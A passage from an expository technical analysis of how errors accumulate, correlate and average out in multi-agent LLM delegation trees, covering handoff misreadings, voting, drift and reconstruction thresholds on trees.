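Errors can also move together without always leaning the same way. Suppose 64 cost estimators rely on one price list. If it is out of date, they may all guess too low this year and too high next year. Over many jobs the errors average zero, but on any one job they hardly cancel. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to the share of agents that answer correctly. As n grows, the variance approaches ρσ² instead of zero. Another way to put it is that n correlated estimates are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. For the renovation with 64 parts, the effect is large even when the correlation is low:

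| Correlation between any two errors | Equivalent number of independent estimates | Typical error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1.25% |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Agents can make correlated errors without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that voters who cannot influence each other, as in a secret ballot, may still share evidence, concepts or a misleading witness. In a delegation tree, leaf agents can also inherit the same misreading from an agent above them.

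Voting has the same problem. Suppose agents are right 90 per cent of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40 per cent of the time on the fifth, because the most prominent source is wrong. Each agent is right 80 per cent of the time overall, as in the example of the security standard, but a majority of five is now right about 86 per cent of the time instead of 94. The majority vote of a very large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy falls to about 80 per cent, the same as one agent's.

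Fortuna and Bertalanič observed much the same limit in 13 models on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. Going from 2 voters to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the question set. Most of the models had to answer before giving any reasoning. The two that reasoned first had less correlated answers and gained more from voting, 7.2 and 2.8 points between one voter and 30. Voting may therefore help more with the reasoning models that developers now use as agents. Making a model's answers more random did not help, because the extra variety was in wrong answers.

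Mixing models from different developers reduces the correlation between their errors but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

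Mixing models worked better for numerical estimates. When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged one answer from each of five models on the rough-estimation questions, the error on a logarithmic scale was 26 per cent smaller than that of the average model. The averaged answer was also more accurate than the best single model's, because the models' biases partly offset each other.

### Unequal weights

The majority vote in the Colombian test may also have lost to the best single model because weaker models had equal votes. Equal weighting can also make an average worse than the best single estimate. If one agent's estimates are typically 2 per cent out and three others' are 10 per cent out, an equal average of the four is about 4.4 per cent out, even if all the errors are independent. The parent would do better to use the good estimate alone, and better still to weight each estimate in inverse proportion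 to its variance.

When the results are parts of a total, the job itself sets the weights. If part i makes up a share wᵢ of the total, and every estimate has the same typical percentage error σ, the total's typical error is

σ√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

With 64 equal shares and a σ of 10 per cent, this gives a typical error of 1.25 per cent. But if one part makes up half the cost and the other 63 share the rest equally, the typical error is about 5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the large part. Splitting the small parts further would barely reduce the error, but splitting the large part would help if the agents who estimate its pieces do not all make the same mistake.

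## How do fan-out and the number of leaves change the chance of any error?

Every leaf needs a brief, so a tree with more leaves has more handoffs and more chances for an agent to misread a brief. If agents misread 1 per cent of briefs, a tree with a fan-out of 4 has about a 4 per cent chance of containing a misreading when it has 4 leaves, and a 97 per cent chance when it has 256. Fan-out matters less than the number of leaves. For a given number of leaves, a smaller fan-out requires more agents in the middle of the tree, but briefing them never quite doubles the number of handoffs.

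### One leaf and the whole tree

The baseline model assumes that nobody corrects a misreading. This is often realistic. In the search systems that *Lost in Delegation* examines, for example, a parent sees only its child's final response.

A leaf is intact if no agent on the path down to it, including the leaf itself, has misread its brief. The chance that a leaf is intact is (1 − ε)^d, or 97.0 per cent in the running example if ε is 1 per cent.

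The expected share of intact leaves is also 97.0 per cent, because it is the average of 64 chances that are all 97.0 per cent. This holds even if the leaves don't succeed or fail independently. Fan-out does not appear in the formula, so a tree of depth 3 has 97.0 per cent of its leaves intact on average whether b is 2 (8 leaves) or 10 (1,000 leaves).

For the whole tree to be free of misreadings, all E handoffs must succeed, which has probability

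(1 − ε)^E.

With 84 handoffs, the chance of no misreading is 0.99^84, or 43 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 57 per cent. Fan-out now matters a great deal. At depth 3, raising it from 2 to 10 increases the number of leaves from 8 to 1,000 and the chance of at least one misreading from 13 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent.

The running example therefore has 97 per cent of its leaves intact on average, but more than half of its runs contain at least one misreading. A typical set of 100 runs would include 43 with no misreadings, 36 with one and 21 with two or more. If each misreading destroys a subtask's value, all 57 flawed products are worthless under a weakest-link rule.

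The same formula appears in Chang and Shrock's *Reliability Polynomials and their Asymptotic Limits for Families of Graphs*, which considers a communication network whose links each work with probability p. If the network is a tree with n points, all the points stay connected with probability p^(n−1), because there is only one route between any two points and so every link must work. Chang and Shrock treat failures of the points themselves as a separate factor, which corresponds to execution error in a delegation tree. If each of the 85 agents also had a 1 per cent chance of spoiling its work in some other way, the chance of a sound product would fall from 43 to about 18 per cent.

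### Adding layers

With a fan-out of 4 and an ε of 1 per cent, the tree grows like this:

| Depth | Leaves | Handoffs | Expected share of intact leaves | Chance of at least one misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 99% | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 98% | 18% |
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 97% | 57% |
| 4 | 256 | 340 | 96% | 97% |

Each new layer adds one handoff to a leaf's path, which lowers the average leaf's chance of avoiding a misreading by about one percentage point. The chance that the whole tree has no misreadings falls much more. A tree of depth 3 consists of four trees of depth 2, each with an extra handoff above it. A tree of depth 2 has an 81.8 per cent chance of having no misreadings, so the larger tree's chance is (0.99 × 0.818)⁴, which is again 43 per cent.

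At least one misreading becomes more likely than not when a tree has about 0.69/ε handoffs, or 69 handoffs when ε is 1 per cent. Halving ε doubles the number of handoffs a tree can have before that point.

Adding children provides no offsetting protection against errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* contrasts agent trees with circuits made of unreliable parts, where several inputs to a component can be copies of the same signal and correct each other. The children in an agent tree usually work on different subtasks, so none can stand in for another. The same paper fits the formula 1 − (1 − q)^h, where h is the number of handoffs and q is the error rate per brief, to 1,012 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Runs with more handoffs went wrong more often, as the formula predicts, but the evidence comes essentially from one system. Runs that are already going badly may also produce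 extra handoffs, which would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

### The same leaves in a different shape

A designer can also keep the 64 leaves and change the number of layers above them:

| Fan-out | Depth | Handoffs | Expected share of intact leaves | Chance of at least one misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 99% | 47% |
| 8 | 2 | 72 | 98% | 52% |
| 4 | 3 | 84 | 97% | 57% |
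| 2 | 6 | 126 | 94% | 72% |

Going from one layer to six raises the chance of a misreading from 47 to 72 per cent. Adding one layer of new leaves to the running example raises it from 57 to 97 per cent.

A short proof shows why the shape has a limited effect. Every agent except the top one receives exactly one brief. If M is the number of agents in the middle of the tree, which both receive a brief and write some, then

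E = L + M.

This is the standard result that a tree has one more point than it has edges. *Tracing evolutionary links between species* (2014) uses it to count the branches of evolutionary trees. The result implies that E is at least L, and equals L when the top agent briefs every leaf directly.

To find the upper limit, count the same briefs by who writes them. The top agent and the M middle agents each write at least two, so L + M is at least 2(M + 1), and M is at most L − 2. Therefore

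L ≤ E ≤ 2L − 2.

The proof holds for any tree in which every parent has at least two children, whether or not the tree is uniform. The number of handoffs reaches the upper limit when every parent has exactly two. Evolutionary trees in which each lineage splits in two have this form. *Clades and clans* (2014) gives such a tree 2n − 1 nodes for n species, so it has 2n − 2 branches.

The deepest tree has less than twice as many handoffs as the flattest, so its chance of avoiding every misreading is never lower than the square of the flattest tree's chance. With 64 leaves, the flat tree avoids every misreading 53 per cent of the time. The square of that is 28 per cent, almost exactly the figure for a fan-out of 2. Adding leaves can lower the chance without any such limit.

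The proof fails if parents delegate to only one child, since this adds handoffs without adding leaves. A chain of 84 agents below the top one, each briefing the next, has a single leaf, but the chance of at least one misreading is still 57 per cent. An agent that passes its whole job to one other agent adds a risk of misinterpretation, so it should have a reason to do so.

By this count, the flattest tree is always best. Production systems are mostly flat. In the 7,244 coding sessions that *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* examined, no subagent delegated further. But one parent may not have room for 64 reports. If its context window holds 20, as in the earlier example, four middle agents with 16 leaves each would fit the limit. That tree has 68 handoffs and just under a 50 per cent chance of a misreading, so a necessary extra layer can add little risk.

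The comparison also assumes that ε stays the same when a parent has more children. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, question this kind of assumption. They model a job as a series of steps that must all succeed. Failures are approximately independent, but an agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up. In their illustration, which uses plausible rather than measured figures, an agent checking a ledger fails on about 1 per cent of transactions at the start, 5 per cent by the 22nd and 19 per cent by the 100th. Handing the rest of the ledger to a fresh agent resets the context, but the handoff can lose information.

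A parent that writes 64 briefs might likewise write the last ones less clearly than the first. If the flat tree's average ε rose from 1 per cent to just over 1.3 per cent while that of the tree with a fan-out of 4 stayed at 1 per cent, the flat tree would lose its advantage. Anchan and Sen found, however, that handoffs can do more good than harm. In their test with one model on one ledger task, a series of agents doing five steps each beat a single agent on jobs of 20, 50 and 100 steps.

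### Inherited errors come in bunches

The chance of a tree without misreadings is 43 per cent. Multiplying the leaves' success rates, as in Kremer's formula, gives 0.97^64, or about 15 per cent, when each leaf fails 3 per cent of the time. This estimate is too low because it treats the leaves as independent, although many of them depend on the same handoffs.

The 64 paths have three handoffs each, or 192 in total, but the tree has only 84. The shortcut counts each top-level handoff 16 times, once for every leaf below it, and each second-level handoff 4 times. This double counting explains the whole difference, since 0.99^192 is 15 per cent and 0.99^84 is 43 per cent.

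Both calculations give an average of 1.9 failed leaves per run. If the leaves were independent, 85 per cent of runs would have at least one failed leaf, and those runs would average about 2.2. In the tree, 57 per cent of runs have at least one, and those runs average about 3.3. Concentrating failures in fewer runs helps under a weakest-link rule, where sixteen failed leaves are no worse than one, but hurts under an averaging rule.

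Leaf failures are strongly clustered. Any given leaf has a 3 per cent chance of failing, but the chance rises to 67 per cent if another leaf with the same parent has failed, because their parent or grandparent has probably misread something. If the failed leaf shares only the top-level branch, the chance is 35 per cent. A failure in another top-level branch leaves the chance at 3 per cent.

In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) proved a general result that covers this case. They call random quantities "associated" if any two non-decreasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more, which roughly means that the functions do not tend to move in opposite directions. Independent quantities are associated, and so are non-decreasing functions of them.

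Each handoff scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the child misreads the brief. A leaf is intact if the scores on its path multiply to 1. Raising a score can never lower this product, so the leaves are associated. Esary and colleagues show that the chance of associated yes-or-no events all happening is at least the product of their separate chances. Multiplying the leaves' success rates therefore may underestimate the chance that all the leaves are intact but never overestimates it, even if the tree is irregular or ε differs between handoffs.

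The opposite holds when a job needs only one success. Huseby and Dahl show in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo, that association makes such a system less reliable than independence would. Suppose a parent asks two leaves the same question and needs only one to understand what the top agent wanted. If the leaves were independent, both would fail 0.09 per cent of the time. In the running example, both fail 2 per cent of the time, nearly always because an agent above them misread the request.

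### Badly written and badly read briefs

A single mistake by a manager can cause several children to misread their briefs. If the manager of the market report puts the same ambiguous sentence about "customers" in all four briefs, all four subagents may misread it. The count of 84 handoffs doesn't account for this, because it assumes that every misreading is a mistake by one child.

If a badly written brief misleads all of a parent's children, the chance of a writing error depends on the number of parents. The running example has 21, counting the top agent. If each parent has a 1 per cent chance of writing badly and the children read perfectly, the chance of any error is 1 − 0.99^21, or 19 per cent. If the parents write perfectly and each child has a 1 per cent chance of reading badly, the chance is 57 per cent. If both kinds of mistake can happen at these rates, it is 65 per cent.

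In both of the first two cases, 97 per cent of leaves are intact on average, because three parents write briefs on the path to each leaf and three children read them. Errors are more clustered when the writing is bad. If the top agent writes badly, all 64 leaves work from the wrong meaning, whereas bad reading by one of its children affects 16.

The shape of the tree affects the chance of an error in writing briefs much more than the chance of an error in reading them. With 64 leaves, a fan-out of 64 gives 1 parent and a 1 per cent chance that at least one parent writes a bad brief. A fan-out of 8 gives 9 parents and a 9 per cent chance, a fan-out of 4 gives 21 parents and a 19 per cent chance, and a fan-out of 2 gives 63 parents and a 47 per cent chance. A developer whose agents mostly fail at writing briefs therefore has a stronger reason to keep the tree flat, and can concentrate on improving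 the few parents that write briefs.

Real briefs often fall between the two extremes. Subagents interpreted Anthropic's unclear instruction to "research the semiconductor shortage" in different ways, so such a brief need not mislead every child. Liu and colleagues' correlation ρ, the chance that one parent's children all succeed or fail together, can represent these intermediate cases. If each child has a 1 per cent chance of error, the running example avoids all errors 43 per cent of the time when ρ is 0, 59 per cent when it is 0.5 and 81 per cent when it is 1.

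*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with different business roles must work together, lists three recurring failures: delegating "with insufficient information", delegating at the wrong time, and not delegating at all. The formula for misreadings does not count the third, in which an agent leaves part of the job undone because it never sends a brief.

### Slow servers

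The same arithmetic applies when large websites wait for slow computers. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) describe services in which a root server sends each request to many leaf servers, often through servers in between, and merges the answers. The user waits for the slowest leaf, so speed follows a weakest-link rule.

In Dean and Barroso's example, a server usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second once in every 100 requests. If a request needs only that server, 1 per cent of requests are slow. If it needs 100 such servers, 63 per cent are slow (1 − 0.99^100). Even when servers are slow only once in 10,000 requests, almost one request in five is slow if it needs 2,000 of them. In a real Google service they measured, 99 per cent of individual leaf requests finished within 10 milliseconds, but the same share of complete requests took up to 140 milliseconds.

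Servers regularly slow down to do background work, such as tidying up their storage. Dean and Barroso suggest that services with a large fan-out sometimes benefit from bunching this work, so that all their servers do it at the same time. If 100 servers each spent 1 per cent of their time on it at random moments, 63 per cent of requests sent to all of them would meet at least one busy server. If they all did it together, only about 1 per cent would.

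To avoid crashing thousands of servers at once, some of Google's search systems also send a request to one or two leaves first, and send it to the rest only if those respond properly. Dean and Barroso call this a canary request. A parent agent could similarly brief one child and read its result before briefing the others. The parent could then catch a badly written brief before every child received it, though the other children could still misread a good one. The parent would also have to wait for the first result and check it carefully.

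### How reliable each handoff has to be

The formula also gives the error rate that a tree can tolerate. For a 95 per cent chance that nobody misreads anything, (1 − ε)^E must equal 0.95, so

ε = 1 − 0.95^(1/E).

To keep the chance of failure at 5 per cent with 84 handoffs, ε must be about 0.06 per cent, or one misreading in roughly 1,600 briefs. A quick way to approximate ε is to divide the acceptable chance of failure by the number of handoffs, and 5 per cent divided by 84 is also about 0.06 per cent.

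ε must fall almost in inverse proportion to the size of the tree. With a fan-out of 4, ε can be as high as 1.3 per cent with 4 leaves, 0.26 per cent with 16 and 0.015 per cent with 256. Changing the tree's shape has less effect. With 64 leaves, ε can be as high as 0.08 per cent in a flat tree and 0.04 per cent in one with a fan-out of 2.

These limits apply to the errors that remain after any checking. If agents misread 1 per cent of briefs, reviewers would have to catch and correct about 94 per cent of the misreadings for the 64-leaf tree to meet the 95 per cent target. They would have to catch and correct 99 per cent if agents misread one brief in sixteen, as *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates. The target also leaves out the person's own brief to the top agent. If the top agent misreads that brief 5 per cent of the time, the person gets a sound product about 90 per cent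 of the time, even when the other 84 handoffs meet their target.

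## How much error survives averaging or voting in a tree?

When a tree averages the results of its leaves, most of the remaining error comes from the few handoffs at the top. A misreading there pushes many leaves in the same direction, so it does not cancel in the average. If every handoff adds an error of the same typical size, the typical error in the average of 64 leaves is about eight times as large when each parent has two children as when the top agent briefs all the leaves itself. When the leaves vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority stays better than chance at any depth if the error rate is below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the majority in a very deep tree is barely better than chance.

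### Drift in an average

Suppose the top agent wants to know how much companies spend on accounting software each year, on average. Each of the 64 leaves estimates this for a different, equally sized group of companies, and the top agent takes the mean. At every handoff, the child's idea of "spending" may differ slightly from the parent's. For example, one child includes training courses, and another leaves out support contracts. The handoff's drift is the effect of this difference on the estimate.

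Each agent passes on its own understanding of the brief, so a leaf's error is the sum of the d drifts on its path. If the drifts are independent and each has mean zero and variance σ², the leaf's error has variance dσ².

A handoff at level j, counting from the top, affects 1/b^j of the leaves, so it moves the mean by 1/b^j of its drift. This adds σ²/b^(2j) to the variance of the mean. The level has b^j handoffs, which together add σ²/b^j. The sum over all levels is

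σ²(1/b + 1/b² + … + 1/b^d) = σ²(1 − b^(−d))/(b − 1).

For 64 leaves, the result depends heavily on the shape of the tree:

| Fan-out | Depth | Variance of one leaf's error | Variance of the mean | Typical error of the mean if σ is £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | σ² | 0.016σ² | £13 |
| 8 | 2 | 2σ² | 0.14σ² | £38 |
| 4 | 3 | 3σ² | 0.33σ² | £57 |
| 2 | 6 | 6σ² | 0.98σ² | £99 |

A chain of agents has only one leaf, so there are no results to average and the variance is dσ². After six handoffs, the typical error is £245.

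In the running example, with a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, the four handoffs at the top cause 76 per cent of the variance of the mean. The 16 below them cause 19 per cent, and the 64 to the leaves cause 5 per cent. Halving the typical drift in the four top briefs would cut the variance by 57 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent for halving the drift in all 64 bottom briefs.

For the same reason, extra depth soon makes little difference. With a fan-out of 4, the variance of the mean is 0.25σ² for 4 leaves, 0.31σ² for 16 and 0.33σ² for 64, and it never exceeds σ²/3. Each new layer makes individual leaves less accurate, but its drifts are averaged over four times as many agents as those in the layer above. The extra leaves do reduce the effect of execution errors. If each of the L leaves also makes an independent error with variance τ², these errors add only τ²/L to the variance of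 the mean.

The formula changes only slightly when the fan-out differs between levels. Suppose no parent can read more than 20 reports, so 64 leaves need a layer of agents between them and the top agent. The top agent could brief 4 agents with 16 leaves each, or 16 agents with 4 leaves each. The variance is (1/4 + 1/64)σ², or 0.27σ², in the first tree and (1/16 + 1/64)σ², or 0.08σ², in the second. The second tree is therefore better for averaging. It is slightly worse under a weakest-link rule, because it has 80 handoffs instead of 68. If agents misread 1 per cent of briefs, the chance of at least one misreading is 55 per cent in the second tree and just under 50 per cent in the first.

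### Lopsided trees

Plain averaging can give one handoff too much influence in an irregular tree. Suppose the top agent asks two children to estimate a number. One estimates it alone, and the other asks nine leaves to estimate it. In a plain average of the ten estimates, nine depend on the same top-level handoff, and the mean has a variance of 0.91σ² from drift. Giving each of the two branches half the weight reduces the variance to 0.53σ².

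The best weights come from treating the tree as a network of resistors. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000) did this in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, which studies how well one can recover a message from the copies that reach the bottom of a tree. They weighted each copy by the current that would flow to it from the top. The same method works for drifts if every handoff counts as an equal resistor. Here it gives the lone child 52.6 per cent of the weight, which is barely better than an even split. These weights can be used only when the leaves estimate the same thing, not parts of a total.

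### Inheritance helps one rule and hurts the other

If the 64 leaves each had an independent error with variance 3σ², the variance of their mean would be 3σ²/64, or 0.047σ². In the tree with a fan-out of 4, each leaf's error has the same variance, but the variance of the mean is 0.33σ², seven times as much. Two leaves with the same parent share two of their three handoffs, so their errors have a correlation of 2/3. Leaves that share only the top-level branch have a correlation of 1/3. The average correlation over all pairs is less than 0.1, yet it reduces the 64 estimates to the equivalent of about nine independent ones.

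Under a weakest-link rule, inheritance has the opposite effect and raises the chance of a product with no misreading. When agents misread 1 per cent of briefs, that chance is 43 per cent for the tree, compared with 15 per cent for independent leaves that fail equally often.

The product's value still varies more in the tree than with independent leaves when misreadings can only destroy value. If each misread leaf is worth nothing and the product's value is the mean of its leaves' values, the product keeps on average 97 per cent of its value in both cases. But that value typically varies by 5.6 percentage points in the tree and by 2.1 points with independent leaves, because inherited misreadings concentrate the damage in fewer runs.

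The shape of the tree also matters much more when results are averaged than under a weakest-link rule. Reducing the fan-out from 64 to 2 multiplies the variance due to drift by 63, but less than doubles the number of handoffs, which determines the weakest-link risk. Adding layers at a fixed fan-out greatly raises that risk but hardly changes the variance.

These comparisons assume that siblings drift independently. If the drifts of one parent's children have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is multiplied by

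1 + (b − 1)ρ.

When a badly written brief makes all the children drift by the same amount, ρ is 1 and the multiplier is b. The variance is then σ² for a flat tree with 64 leaves, 1.3σ² for a fan-out of 4 and 2.0σ² for a fan-out of 2. The flat tree is still best, but by a factor of 2 instead of 63, because its single parent's mistake reaches every leaf. A developer who flattens a tree to improve averaging gains much less if the agents' main weakness is writing briefs.

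### Averages on the way up

Errors can also enter while results travel back to the top. Liu and colleagues model leaves that all estimate the same number. Each parent averages its children's reports and sends the result up, and each report picks up an independent distortion with variance σ² on the way. If the leaves are perfect and nothing else correlates their errors, the variance at the top is the same as for drift on the way down. In both cases, a distortion near the top has more influence than one near the bottom because it is averaged with fewer other reports.

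Liu and colleagues then assume that siblings' estimates have a correlation ρ at every level. If the children's estimates have variance v, their parent's average has variance

av + σ²/b, where a = ρ + (1 − ρ)/b.

The factor a is less than 1, so each layer reduces the error that it receives and adds a fixed amount of new error. In a deep tree the two effects balance, and the variance settles at

σ²/((b − 1)(1 − ρ)).

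With a fan-out of 4, this floor is 0.33σ² if ρ is 0, 0.67σ² if ρ is 0.5 and 3.3σ² if ρ is 0.9. A larger fan-out, agents whose errors are less alike, or longer messages that reduce the distortion can lower the floor, but more layers cannot.

If the leaves are already more accurate than the floor, adding layers makes the result worse. With a fan-out of 4, a ρ of 0.5, and leaves whose own estimates have a variance of 0.5σ², one layer of averaging raises the variance to 0.56σ², a second to 0.60σ² and a third to 0.63σ². The top agent would do better to produce one such estimate itself than to combine 64 through three layers. Better still, it could read all 64 reports directly, if they fit in its context window. The variance would then be 0.27σ², even with a correlation of 0.5 between any two leaves.

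Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a single agent able to read every leaf's message could always do at least as well as a tree that summarises the messages on the way up, because summaries can lose information but not add any.

Their floor may be too low for trees of identical agents. The model applies the same ρ at each level, which makes distant leaves less correlated than siblings. With a fan-out of 4 and a ρ of 0.5, cousins have a correlation of about 0.31, and leaves in different top-level branches about 0.20. Three layers of averaging then reduce the leaves' own variance to 24 per cent of its original value. But if all the leaves are copies of one model with the same blind spots, any two may have a correlation of 0.5, wherever they are in the tree. Averaging the 64 leaves would then leave 51 per cent of the variance, and adding more layers could not bring it below 50 per cent.

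### A yes-or-no instruction on the way down

Some instructions have only two possible readings. Suppose the top agent decides that companies on a free trial count as customers. Each agent passes this rule to its children, and each child has a chance ε of getting it backwards. Unlike in the baseline model, a second reversal restores the original rule. Someone then asks all the leaves which rule they followed and takes the majority answer.

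Give an agent a score of 1 if it has the original rule and −1 if it has the opposite. Each handoff multiplies the score by 1 with probability 1 − ε and by −1 with probability ε, so it multiplies the average score by

θ = 1 − 2ε.

After d handoffs, the average score is θ^d, and a single leaf has the right rule with probability (1 + θ^d)/2, which approaches one half as d grows. Von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, derived the same decay for an unreliable memory unit that keeps repeating a signal. He described the result as irrelevance rather than incorrectness, because an output that is right half the time is unrelated to the original signal.

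A tree loses information in the same way along each path, but it also produces more copies. To see which effect wins, divide every agent's score by the average for its level, so that the scaled scores average 1 throughout the tree. The scaled score then changes at each handoff by a random amount that averages zero, just like a drift. The difference is that the amounts grow with depth, because the scaling magnifies weaker signals more. A handoff at level k adds a variance of (1 − θ²)/θ^(2k). Averaging over the b^k handoffs at that level divides this by b^k, so the mean scaled score of all the leaves has a variance of

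(1 − θ²)[1/(bθ²) + 1/(bθ²)² + … + 1/(bθ²)^d].

If bθ² is greater than 1, each term is smaller than the one before, and the total stays below a fixed limit at any depth. If bθ² is less than 1, the terms grow and random variation eventually swamps the signal. The poll therefore stays informative at any depth only if

b(1 − 2ε)² > 1.

This is the Kesten–Stigum condition. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) traces it to Kesten and Stigum's 1966 paper on branching processes, which describe how populations with several types of individual grow. A poll can tolerate an error rate of up to 14.6 per cent for a fan-out of 2, 21.1 per cent for 3 and 25 per cent for 4.

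Results differ greatly on either side of the limit. With a fan-out of 4 and an ε of 20 per cent, a leaf at depth 10 has the right rule only 50.3 per cent of the time. Yet Evans and colleagues proved a bound that implies a majority vote of all the leaves is right at least 70 per cent of the time, however deep the tree. With the same fan-out and an ε of 30 per cent, another of their bounds implies that a poll of all 1.1 trillion leaves at depth 20 is right at most 50.8 per cent of the time.

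Evans and colleagues show that in a very deep tree, even the best possible method of reading the leaves' answers stops working at the same error rate as majority voting. That method can use the whole pattern of answers, such as which leaves share a parent, and it sometimes disagrees with the majority. Mossel, in *Survey: Information flow on trees*, calls the shared limit surprising. Other researchers had settled the case of regular trees in 1995, and Evans and colleagues extended the result to irregular ones, where a kind of average fan-out replaces b.

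The limit changes if an instruction has more than two readings. Suppose there are three, and an agent that misreads is equally likely to choose either wrong one. With a fan-out of 4, a count of the leaves' answers then stays informative at any depth if fewer than one in three handoffs go wrong, instead of one in four. This follows from a general version of the condition, in which θ measures how much of the original signal survives one handoff. Mossel and Peres prove in *Information flow on trees* that when the error rate is too high to meet that condition, the counts eventually carry no information about the original message. They also give examples in which the arrangement of the answers is informative even then.

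With the running example's ε of 1 per cent and fan-out of 4, the poll's majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time at any depth. But knowing which rule the top agent gave does not correct the work of the leaves that followed the other rule. If each leaf covers a different industry, about 3 per cent of the industries in the 64-leaf tree still have the wrong customers, and the poll only helps the top agent identify those industries.

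### Majorities on the way up

Voting can also happen at every level. Suppose the leaves answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each parent sends up only the majority verdict from three reports. Each verdict has probability ε of being reversed on the way. The answers start at the bottom of the tree, unlike the instruction about free trials, which started at the top.

Von Neumann analysed this arrangement as a way to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. If each incoming report is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Allowing for a reversal on the way up, the parent's own report is wrong with probability

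ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When η is close to one half, a majority of three multiplies the reports' small advantage over chance by about 1.5, and the noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage can therefore survive many layers only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, which requires ε to be less than 1/6.

Below that limit, the error rate of the reports settles at about 1 per cent if ε is 1 per cent, 11 per cent if ε is 8 per cent, and 31 per cent if ε is 15 per cent. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50 per cent, however accurate the original answers were.

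The effect appears in shallow trees too. Suppose a tree has 27 leaves with three layers of agents above them, and each leaf is right 80 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of reports get reversed, the first layer of parents is right 87 per cent of the time, the next layer 92 per cent and the top agent 96 per cent. If 20 per cent get reversed, the figures are 76, 73 and 70 per cent, so the top agent is less reliable than a single leaf.

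A majority vote at each level can also be used to recover the instruction about free trials, by combining the leaves' answers branch by branch instead of in one poll. The noise then comes from copying the instruction down, and the counting is perfect. Evans and colleagues point out that the two problems nevertheless lead to exactly the same recursion, so layered voting has the same limits in both. For an instruction on the way down, it fails sooner than a single poll:

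| Fan-out | Error limit with a majority at each level | Error limit with one poll of all leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Voting in a tree loses accuracy because each branch is reduced to one verdict, so a unanimous branch and a branch split two to one report the same result. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated the effect for nine workers who each err 20 per cent of the time. A supervisor who sees all nine votes reaches the wrong verdict 1.96 per cent of the time. If three team leads each pass on only the majority verdict of their three workers, the supervisor is wrong 3.02 per cent of the time. For example, when two teams each vote two to one in favour and the third votes unanimously against, two of the three leads report a "yes" even though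 only four of the nine workers voted for it.

If the leads pass on the number of "yes" votes instead, the error returns to 1.96 per cent, because the supervisor can add up the counts. AI agents can report a count as easily as a verdict, and in a tree with 64 leaves no count needs more than two digits. Evans and colleagues note that in their trees, too, each agent needs to store only a number whose length grows in proportion to the depth. They conjecture that any method that limits each agent to a fixed amount of memory must fail at a lower error rate than a full poll does.

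### Votes that go wrong together

The calculations for votes on the way up so far assume that agents' errors are independent before the reports travel. Liu and colleagues add their correlation ρ, the chance that siblings are all right or all wrong together. A majority of identical votes is no better than any one of them. The gain from one layer, for reports that are only slightly better than chance, is therefore

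(1 − 2ε)[ρ + (1 − ρ)f],

where f is the gain from a majority of independent reports, which is 1.5 for three children and 1.875 for five. If the whole expression is greater than 1, a deep tree amplifies a weak signal until its accuracy reaches a stable level. Otherwise its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent. With three children, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the largest tolerable ε from 16.7 to 10 per cent.

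Liu and colleagues also prove that f never exceeds √b, so even with perfect communication, making a tree four times larger can at most double its advantage over chance. Developers may therefore get more from a fixed budget by improving one agent, if its accuracy rises quickly enough with extra computing time.

To test the formula, Liu and colleagues simulated trees in which every parent has five children, 20 per cent of reports get reversed and each leaf is right 52.5 per cent of the time. They varied ρ from 0 to 0.8. According to the formula, the accuracy of a very deep tree should approach 85 per cent at ρ = 0, 78 per cent at ρ = 0.1 and 65 per cent at ρ = 0.2. Once ρ exceeds about 0.24, accuracy should fall to 50 per cent. The results, from 50,000 runs, closely matched these predictions.

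The simulations used artificial votes that followed the model's assumptions, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that AI agents behave this way. Anchan and Sen express the same reservation. Liu and colleagues describe ρ and message reliability as rough summaries that may vary with the prompt, the task and the level of the tree. They present the theory as a guide to what limits a system, not a way to make precise forecasts.

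The simulated trees were also 10 and 30 layers deep, far deeper than the mostly flat systems developers use. A tree with a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 10 has almost 10 million leaves. Even with no correlation, the formula gives its top agent an accuracy of at most 58 per cent, because the signal is still growing at that depth. For a tree of two or three layers, calculating the accuracy layer by layer is more informative than knowing which side of the threshold the tree is on.

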